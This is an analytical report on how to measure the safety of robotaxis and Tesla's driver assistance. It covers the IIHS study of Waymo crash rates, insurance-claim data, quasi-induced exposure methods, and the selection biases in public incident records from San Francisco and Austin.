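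FSD's crash counts have also grown. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in November. Motorhead found 950 crashes with an airbag deployment between January and September, up from about 350 a year earlier, and says Tesla's reports show fewer miles between collisions. Part of that decline may come from harder driving conditions, because the share of FSD miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. At Tesla's US average rates, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%. Researchers could separate the rest from growth in mileage if Tesla published monthly miles by road type alongside its crashes.

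## Whether outside analysts reach the same answer

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, researchers at IIHS were able to recalculate its crash rate in July 2026 using their own rules for counting crashes and their own human benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

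### How IIHS counted crashes

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order for crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same crash, because companies filed updates and General Motors sent in its own copy of each Cruise report. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also dropped two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

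Most of the 736 crashes were minor. Waymo's own method raises the human crash rate to allow for crashes that drivers never report, whereas IIHS removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported. IIHS researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't display a well-known company's name. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

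IIHS counted 159 of the 736 crashes (22%) as police-reportable. Of these, 80 were definite cases and 79 were possible ones. Including the possible cases makes the robotaxis look worse than counting only the definite ones would. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate (0.28 against 1.49). The table's intervals for individual cities are calculated from the crash counts using the exact Poisson method.

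| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
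| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin result is very weak evidence, because Waymo had two crashes there and human drivers would have had 1.9. The overall benchmark is also flawed, because Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the benchmark to 3.84 and changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

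The disagreement over San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo's figures show its largest improvement there, a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome, since IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes in the city. Much of the rest comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before its correction for unreported crashes, while IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the surrounding ones, IIHS understated Waymo's improvement.

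The federal estimate of human driving in the San Francisco area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, when Waymo drove most of its miles there. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the new estimate is too high, the human crash rate calculated from it is too low, and Waymo again looks worse than it should.

### What IIHS took from Waymo

IIHS paid for the study, decided which crashes to count, and based its benchmark on state crash records and federal mileage estimates. But it took Waymo's mileage from a paper by the company's researchers, and Waymo wrote the narratives of its crashes. Nearly all the narratives in the federal files had some information blacked out. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on the RAVE checklist.

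An error in the mileage would also affect IIHS's result, but 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, made an earlier comparison using mileage that companies had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission. They calculated 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Waymo had driven only about a million miles, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Cruise's rate was far higher, at about 59 crashes per million miles under one state permit and 64 under another. Outside analysts can thus reach unfavorable answers if they can get the mileage.

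The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) quotes Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher as saying that the IIHS study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), the company compared the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found with the 79% in its own study of 56.7 million miles. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo didn't get its result by choosing a convenient benchmark or counting rule, but much weaker evidence that the records are accurate, because both studies rely on Waymo's mileage and many of the same crash reports.

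The study also doesn't support Waymo's claim, quoted by Axios, that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". IIHS's figures amount to about a third as many reportable crashes and a fifth as many injury crashes.

### Objections to the IIHS study

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The sorting matters because without IIHS's reasonable-person test, Waymo's driverless cars have 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Comparing all 372 with the human rate would be as uneven as the critics' comparisons for Tesla's robotaxis, but the conclusion depends on IIHS having identified the minor crashes correctly.

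Teoh and colleagues call this subjective judgement perhaps the study's main limitation. They checked it against whether the federal files mentioned the police. The files mentioned them for 68% of the crashes the researchers had judged reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was, if anything, biased against the robotaxis.

That conclusion is doubtful. Applying those percentages to the number of crashes in each group gives about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 that IIHS counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 involved the police, and Waymo's reduction would be 59% instead of 68%. But police may respond to a robotaxi crash that they would have ignored between two ordinary cars. The whole gap would disappear only if IIHS had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308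 driverless Waymo crashes that it judged too minor.

Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* pointed out that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds could make Waymo's crashes rarer and milder. IIHS couldn't adjust for this because it had no mileage by speed limit, so Henry Liu's objection about slow streets still stands. Electrek also wanted a benchmark of good human driving. Teoh and colleagues accept this as a legitimate but separate question, and say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

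Empty cars explain some of Waymo's improvement on injuries, but not most of it. Of the 33 reportable crashes with someone inside the Waymo car, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown injury outcome. Of the 31 crashes of empty cars, 6 did. If the empty cars had carried people and had injuries at the same rate as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's reduction would then be about 66% instead of 75%, counting unknown outcomes on both sides.

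Some types of crash were also too rare to compare. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. The interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many, so the study can't show whether robotaxis are safer or more dangerous for cyclists.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objected that IIHS, like Waymo, counted only collisions. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, took the opposite lesson from the study. Its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* urged people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". This is good advice about crash risk, but it doesn't address Streetsblog's objection to counting only collisions.

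### What insurance claims add

Liability claims can reveal crashes that a company has failed to report, because someone other than the company initiates them. A driver who thinks a Waymo robotaxi damaged their car has a financial reason to file a claim, whatever Waymo reports to NHTSA.

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, counted such claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than the roughly 75 and 25 expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Allowing for chance in Waymo's small counts, the reductions could be as low as 77% and 71%.

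The paper also compares Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these models. Its advantage hardly changed, so having newer vehicles explains little of it.

Outsiders filed the claims, but the analysis came largely from Waymo, which worked with Swiss Re, a reinsurer. The authors include Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, as well as Scanlon and Victor. Waymo also supplied the mileage. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work because access to insurance data is limited.

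Claims also measure something different from crashes. Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility. Some people may be quicker to claim against a large technology company, which would make Waymo look worse, while others never claim. Waymo (2024) described the results as robust evidence that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. The low number of claims supports this, but a missing claim doesn't prove that the other driver was at fault. For example, a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may contribute to a crash without anyone making a successful claim.

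Insurers pricing robotaxi coverage still depend on the company for mileage figures. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, combined 648 Waymo crashes in the federal files with about 116 million miles estimated from the company's disclosures. The model gave each city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in that city's estimate. The rest went to the pooled record, because a single city's crash rate is fairly uncertain even with this much driving.

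### Measuring exposure without mileage

Traffic researchers can compare drivers whose mileage they don't know by using quasi-induced exposure, a method that treats the vehicles other drivers hit as a sample of the traffic on the road.

Suppose a city has 1,000 rear-end crashes, and robotaxis are the struck vehicle in 20 of them and the striking vehicle in 4. An inattentive driver hits whatever is in front, so the struck vehicles should roughly resemble traffic as a whole. Robotaxis are 2% of the struck vehicles, so they are probably about 2% of traffic. If they ran into other vehicles as often as everyone else, they would also be the striking vehicle in about 20 crashes, but they are in only 4, a fifth as many.

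*Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) gives the general formula, called the crash involvement ratio:

Ratio = (striking vehicles in the group / all striking vehicles) ÷ (struck vehicles in the group / all struck vehicles)

A ratio above 1 means that a group strikes other vehicles more often than its share of traffic would suggest. In that paper, vehicles driven by people under 25 and vehicles at least 10 years old were overrepresented among the striking vehicles. So were vehicles without driver-assistance features, though largely because those vehicles tend to be older. The ratio alone doesn't show why a group hits other vehicles unusually often.

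Each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the two totals are equal across all vehicles and their ratio is 1. The robotaxis' ratio is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2.

IIHS's data allow a check on the method because they include both mileage and the role of each car. Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, and other drivers rear-ended them 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, or 85% below the human level. Using mileage, IIHS found a 91% reduction. The results differ because other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Neither result is precise, because Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, but both suggest that they do so less often than human drivers.

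### A comparison covering every company

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang, who wrote the insurance-pricing paper, applied this method to all the companies that report ADS crashes. The paper covers 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, excluding duplicates and ineligible cases. The comparison with human drivers uses only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, because the human-driver data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024.

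Jang looked at rear-end crashes that involved at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, a striking ratio of 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, the dominant company in the data, the ratio was 0.143, with a much wider interval of 0 to 0.45 that was still below the human level of 1.

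The ratio would be misleadingly low if robotaxis provoked other drivers into hitting them, for example by braking abruptly. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that the most common crash involving early test vehicles was a conventional car hitting one from behind, and that such crashes were twice as frequent as for conventional cars. The Goodall study that Virginia cited put the rate at five times the national one. If the fivefold rate still held, Jang's ratio of 0.121 would correspond to about 0.6, and the top of its interval would exceed 1. But IIHS found more recently that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often than human-driven ones, so a correction that large is unlikely, at least for Waymo.

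A fleet with a low striking ratio can also have a high crash rate. Most of the driverless crashes outside Waymo were Cruise's, and Chen and Shladover found that Cruise crashed far more often per mile than Uber drivers did. A fleet may rarely hit the car in front and still crash often at intersections, or have too many crashes of every kind. Quasi-induced exposure can't replace mileage, but it can test one aspect of driving at companies that keep their mileage private.

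### What the mix of crashes can show

Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which again requires no mileage data. Crashes with no other road user, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash and weighted the human data. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

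A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and a robotaxi fleet has 300 over the same distance, with 15 single-vehicle crashes each. The fleet's share is 5%, a third of the human share, although it has just as many single-vehicle crashes and three times as many crashes in total. IIHS found that Waymo did have 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, but the share alone doesn't show whether other companies have fewer too.

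The result for single-vehicle crashes is also the more reliable of the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the large language model Jang used to classify the narratives, labeled too many crashes as single-vehicle, and correcting this makes the difference from human drivers larger. Jang couldn't directly check the model's labels for turns across another vehicle's path. A cruder count, based on which vehicles the companies had recorded as turning left or making a U-turn, also showed a smaller share for driverless cars in the main comparisons, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which robotaxis drive.

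Some apparent differences came from how companies handle their cars and fill in the forms. Only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 of the 2,450 incidents, and only the other vehicle did in 159. The automated car is usually the stationary one, hit by the other vehicle, so damage alone doesn't explain this difference. Fleets often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash made the share of backing crashes appear 10 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the comparison.

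The forms also make it easy to leave out a whole company by accident. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only the crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "None" will get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

An earlier study that did not use mileage data was less favorable to automated vehicles in some conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones, matching accidents that happened in similar circumstances to reduce distortion from factors such as weather. Accidents involving automated vehicles were less likely than those involving human-driven vehicles in most of the matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely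 at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

These ratios have to be interpreted carefully because the data include only vehicles that crashed. If automated vehicles did an unusually large share of their driving at dusk, a larger share of their accidents would happen then, even if they drove as well as people. The turning result doesn't directly contradict Jang's, because the earlier study grouped all turns together and included driver-assistance vehicles, which a human supervises.

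### How company narratives affect the reading

Analysts who read crash narratives are relying on the company's account, and Jang found evidence that its wording matters. According to the fields in which companies record the point of contact, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 of the crashes examined. A language model that read the narratives identified only 7 of these, although Jang had told it to go by the contact between the vehicles and ignore fault. Using the model's readings lowered the estimated share of crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang calculated the striking ratio from the contact fields instead.

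Human readers may do better than the model. Working from narratives, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS judged the automated car to be the striking vehicle in 14% of the crashes they considered reportable. The two sets of crashes differ, but there is no sign that the researchers missed most crashes of this kind, as the model did.

Narratives also omit facts that the company recorded elsewhere in the same report. Jang checked the crashes that the model had classified as too minor to report to the police. The table shows how often the model made that classification when the narrative omitted a recorded fact that should have changed it.

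| Fact recorded elsewhere in the report | Crashes with that fact | Judged too minor, with the fact missing from the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| An injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| An airbag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| A named police agency | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

These omissions may not be deliberate, since a company may see no reason to repeat in the narrative what it has already entered in another field. But they make robotaxi crashes look milder to anyone who reads only the narrative. IIHS avoided this problem for airbags by counting any crash as reportable if the federal data recorded a deployment. Missing details about damage were more likely to affect its analysis, because the narrative was often the only source for them.

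Jang's model classified 26.8% of the crashes IIHS studied as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If IIHS's count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, it would go from 64 to about 79, and Waymo's reduction would be 61% instead of 68%. The model and the IIHS researchers used the same narratives, so this comparison tests how the crashes were classified, not whether the narratives are accurate.

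The companies also supply the contact and injury fields, so checking them would require matching them with police records, which Virginia asked NHTSA to make possible.

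## How far public incident records distort the picture

Third-party incident records don't depend on a company's wording, but they have selection bias. A simple model of how an event becomes a record helps us judge how much that bias matters.

### From event to record

A robotaxi stall in a bus lane will appear in a public database only if someone notices it, realizes that the car is driverless, records the stall and passes the record to someone who publishes it. The database's editors or software must then find and accept the report. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain for AI incidents of every kind and note that the biases at each step multiply.

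If people notice half of all stalls, record 40% of those and publish a quarter of the records, and a database takes in a tenth of what they publish, the capture probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The number of entries to expect is:

Observed count = exposure × true rate × capture probability

A fleet that drives 10 million miles and stalls 100 times per million miles will have 1,000 stalls, and the database will contain about five of them. If the number in the database later rises to ten, the fleet may have driven twice as far, stalled twice as often per mile, or met twice as many people willing to post a video.

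Dividing by miles removes exposure from the formula but leaves capture in it. A comparison between robotaxis and human drivers therefore becomes:

Observed ratio per mile = (robotaxi rate ÷ human rate) × (robotaxi capture ÷ human capture)

Suppose robotaxis and human drivers each cover 100 million miles. The human drivers have 1,000 near misses and the robotaxis have 200, so the robotaxis are five times safer. Bystanders post videos of 5% of the robotaxis' near misses but only 0.1% of the human drivers', which makes ten videos of robotaxi near misses and one of a human driver's. The observed ratio of robotaxi to human near misses is therefore 10, which is the true ratio (0.2) multiplied by the capture ratio (50).

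If there are ten times as many near-miss videos per mile of robotaxis as of human-driven cars, the robotaxis are more dangerous only if their near misses are less than ten times as likely to end up online. Without a rough estimate of this capture ratio, the videos can't show which is more dangerous.

Public incident records distort the picture least for the worst events. Police and reporters learn of nearly every road death, so the recorded number of deaths is probably close to the true number. Minor events, such as a car blocking a lane for two minutes, could happen many times more often than they are recorded.

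### What makes capture more or less likely

Bystanders can tell which fleet a robotaxi belongs to by its roof sensors and company logo. Someone stuck behind an ordinary car usually can't tell whether the driver works for Uber, and has little reason to film it. Busy districts also have more witnesses and cameras than quiet ones.

These influences are hard to separate from exposure. *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023) reported that 81% of the incidents with a known time happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. City officials couldn't tell whether the cars had trouble in the dark, had trouble when carrying passengers, or drove mostly at night.

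Incidents can also go unrecorded because witnesses don't have time to report them. In a later letter to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) said it had begun tracking reports from bus drivers, firefighters and street maintenance workers. School crossing guards, parking officers and many police officers often saw robotaxi errors, but stopping to file a report would have interfered with their work. Most of the city's records of obstructed emergency crews therefore came from the fire department, and the city warned that this didn't mean the police had fewer problems.

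Publicity can also raise the share of incidents that get recorded, as it does for drug side effects, and so can a campaign. The activist group Safe Street Rebel tallied Cruise incidents on social media in the summer of 2023, and its list appears in Strong Towns' *San Francisco’s “Robo-Taxis” Are Causing More Than Headaches*. The group found at least three incidents on 25 of the 29 days up to August 25. People who search every day will find far more incidents than people who come across a clip by chance, and nobody was searching this way for incidents involving ordinary taxis.

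Duplicate reports inflate a count further, because three people may report the same stalled car. Failures that go unnoticed lower the count because nobody reports them. If a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back in time, the pedestrian may never know anything went wrong, and the only evidence will be in the company's sensor data.

### How public databases choose their entries

| Record | How an event gets in | Main weakness |
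|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors review them | Misses events that no outlet covered |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | Software gathers groups of news articles, and a language model classifies them | Splits one event into several entries and lists general news stories as incidents |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model classifies incidents taken from the AIID | Misses whatever the AIID misses |
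| Owner-run Tesla logs | Volunteers record their own drives and the times they took over | Volunteers may differ from other owners and may forget uneventful drives |

The AIID accepts near misses as well as actual harm. It contained 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. A small group of 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions, and most of them send in articles they happen to read.

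The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) in its monitor at the same time. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a crash in January, a lawsuit over it in March and a magazine article about it in June can become three entries. The OECD's larger total therefore doesn't mean that its monitor covers six times as many events.

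The opposite error occurs when one entry covers many events. OECD's *Self-Driving Cars Disrupt Emergency Services and Raise Privacy Concerns in San Francisco* (2023) is a single entry covering repeated obstructions of emergency vehicles and the police's use of robotaxi video. OECD's *Robotaxi Malfunctions and Safety Concerns in San Francisco Highlight AI Risks* (2023), which followed six weeks later, is another single entry covering many events from the same dispute. Counting entries would give two, although there were many events and only one dispute.

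Mengesha and colleagues tested both databases on how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, among American users. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The AIID had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but one of the 2025 entries concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. With entries like that included, the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

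The researchers then used company data and surveys to estimate harm and exposure separately. They calculated that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, while matching OECD entries rose almost tenfold. Both percentages are probably too high, because they come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers also applied OpenAI's results to every other chatbot, and they estimated from their model only a 59% probability that more people were exposed while the harm per conversation fell.

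San Francisco's records give a rough idea of how many robotaxi incidents the AIID misses. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), an audit of incident databases, found 12 AIID incidents involving Cruise. By August 2023, the city had recorded 431 separate incidents involving Cruise's driverless cars. Even if all 12 entries came from San Francisco and each covered a single event, the database would include fewer than 3% of the incidents the city knew about.

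The same audit found 39 incidents for Tesla, more than for any other company. This count is weak evidence of how Tesla's cars drive, because Tesla has far more cars on the road than Cruise ever did and gets a lot of news coverage.

The share of incidents that get recorded probably changes over time as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that public interest in AI increases reporting to the AIID, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. Its authors suspect that the second effect is much larger. If they are right, robotaxi entries could fall over the next few years just because reporters have lost interest.

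Developers' internal records may be more complete than these databases, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyze such records or use them to hold a company to account.

### Owner-run logs of Tesla driving

Some Tesla owners keep shared records of how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs. The best known, the FSD Community Tracker, collects the miles they drive with the software and each time they had to take over, including the takeovers they consider critical to safety. Because it includes miles driven, it can be used to calculate takeovers per mile, whereas the news-based databases have no mileage from which to calculate a rate.

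In a log of this kind, events and miles each have their own probability of being recorded. Suppose owners drive 100,000 miles and take over 50 times for safety reasons, or once every 2,000 miles. If they log every takeover but forget half of the miles on which nothing happened, the logged rate will be one takeover every 1,000 miles, twice the true rate. Enthusiasts who prefer to log their best drives would make the software look better than it is.

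Even complete logs would cover only the owners who volunteer, on the roads they choose. Takeovers also depend on a driver's judgement that something is about to go wrong, and a nervous driver will make that judgement more often than a relaxed one. If the same people keep logging similar trips, the logs are better suited to comparing software versions than to comparing Tesla with human drivers, because nobody records when a passenger would have wanted to take over from a human driver.

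### The San Francisco dispute of 2023

Cruise received permission in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. That September, the city told NHTSA about 48 incidents in which Cruise cars had stopped in traffic for no apparent reason. It had learned of 28 from 911 calls and 20 from social media. By May 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, was preparing to let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. The city objected, citing incident reports and an injury rate it had calculated itself.

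Tumlin and colleagues counted 101 incidents involving Cruise in the last seven months of 2022 and 154 in the first four months of 2023. But the city had begun collecting reports from more of its workers. Between February and March, reports about Cruise rose from 19 to 59 and reports about Waymo from 10 to 34. The two companies used different software, so their driving is unlikely to have become three times worse in the same month. Both were expanding, but the change in reporting may explain part of the increase.

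Fire department records attracted the most attention. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained about 15 reports of robotaxis interfering with fire engines or emergency scenes. In one case from January 2023, a firefighter at a fire smashed a Cruise car's window to stop the car. By August the department had written about 55 reports. Mission Local (2023) reported that the department had renamed its "Unusual Occurrence" form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June. Firefighters are probably more likely to report robotaxis when they have a form with that name, but it gives them no reason to report a delivery van that blocks the same street.

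The city calculated its injury rate from federal crash reports and the mileage that companies had filed in California for June to November 2022. It published the Waymo estimate in *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023). The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts by the exact Poisson method.

| | Cruise | Waymo |
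|---|---|---|
| Miles | 789,976 | 1,922,825 |
| Injury crashes | 4 | 2 |
| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | 506 | 104 |
| Multiple of the national rate of 80 injuries | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 95% interval for the multiple | 1.7 to 16 | 0.2 to 4.7 |

Chance alone doesn't explain Cruise's result, but the choice of benchmark might. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. IIHS's later benchmark for the wider San Francisco area is 127 injury crashes per 100 million miles, which would put Cruise at about four times the human rate. Waymo's benchmark for the streets where its cars drive is about 460 before correcting for unreported crashes, which would put Cruise only about 10% above the human rate. Waymo's rate of 104 is below both benchmarks. Nearly half of Cruise's miles also had a test driver aboard, so the estimate for Cruise doesn't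 describe driverless cars alone.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144*, which approved Waymo's expansion, criticized the city for extrapolating from less than 2 million miles and ignoring differences between road types. It also examined the two Waymo crashes, both of which involved Waymo cars with test drivers. In one, a car rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red arrow. In the other, a driver swerved around a Waymo car and later alleged contact with a pickup truck, but nothing touched the Waymo car.

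The objections about sample size and road type were sound, but the one about responsibility was only half right. Police databases wouldn't count the Waymo car in the crash it never touched, and leaving that crash out reduces the multiple from 1.3 to about 0.65. But human benchmarks include drivers hit from behind, so the other crash should be counted.

The commission also dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" that weren't robust enough to change its findings, although it agreed that blocked streets and emergency scenes were hazards and had no better data on them. At a hearing that August, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told the commission in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that the city knew of almost 600 incidents, probably a fraction of the total, and that neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded emergency crews.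 The commission had begun work on new reporting rules in May but approved both expansions on August 10 without waiting for them.

The industry wanted a different comparison with human drivers. Cruise published a benchmark for human ride-hail drivers of one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles, or almost 1,200 per 100 million miles. This benchmark is about 15 times the city's because it counts crashes that could have hurt someone on streets like San Francisco's, while the city's counts people actually injured on all American roads. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a reasonable request that the city and the state publish comparable data on human drivers, but it asked only for data on crashes.

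According to the city, Cruise preferred to report only stops that required staff to retrieve the car. That would have left out cars that blocked a street and then drove off. Cruise had also told NHTSA that technical improvements had prevented another incident on the scale of June 2022, when 13 of its cars stopped together on Gough Street. On August 11, the day after the vote, ten of its cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood.

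In one case, robotaxis allegedly delayed emergency crews treating a man who then died. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* treated such concerns as serious but pointed out that a human-driven bus had struck the man. People searching for robotaxi incidents would find this death, but few would look for it in a list of bus crashes.

On August 17, the city conceded that there were too few driverless miles to draw statistically significant conclusions about crash rates. That night a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s streets*). The city's multiples were unreliable, but the city had ranked the two companies in the same order as Chen and Shladover's study did the following year.

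### Austin's public log

Austin currently publishes a similar record. According to City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, transportation staff compile the log from other city departments and from calls to 3-1-1, the city's non-emergency line, and update it every Monday. They exclude incidents that appeared only on social media. This rule keeps out the results of searches like Safe Street Rebel's, but also excludes genuine videos that nobody calls the city about.

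The log had 230 entries in early March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune, and officials cited 248 at the end of April. The 18 new entries came in about seven weeks, soon after the video of the blocked ambulance had spread. The cars may have caused more trouble, more cars may have been on the road, or more people may have learned that they could complain.

Special events also affect the log. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) found 19 reports about Waymo cars by December. Police had filed three of them on a single day in October, when the city was hosting a Formula 1 race and a major football game. Road closures and officers directing traffic are difficult for robotaxis, so the problems were probably real, but far more police were also on the streets to see them.

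The log contains no mileage. Fleet size is a rough substitute, and an undated City of Austin presentation lists more than 100 cars from Waymo, about 40 from Avride, about 20 each from Tesla and Zoox, and about 12 from Volkswagen. Waymo had over half the cars, so it would account for over half the entries even if every company's cars drove equally well. Its share would be higher if its cars spent more hours on the road than those of companies still testing.

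Comparing cities is harder because they collect reports differently. San Francisco recorded about 26 incidents a month for Cruise alone, while Austin has averaged fewer than ten a month for all companies. Austin's robotaxis may have caused less trouble, but San Francisco also gathered reports more actively, including from social media posts. In Dallas, where Waymo launched in February 2026, the Dallas Observer (2026) found that the city offered residents no such log, so the absence of entries there isn't evidence of how the cars behave.

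### Three checks for any incident record

Public incident records depend partly on who was looking. A firefighter who couldn't reach a fire is a better witness than someone who saw a cropped clip, and an activist who searches for failures will find more of them than a busy police officer. These differences affect how to interpret the total number of reports, though they don't make any particular report false.

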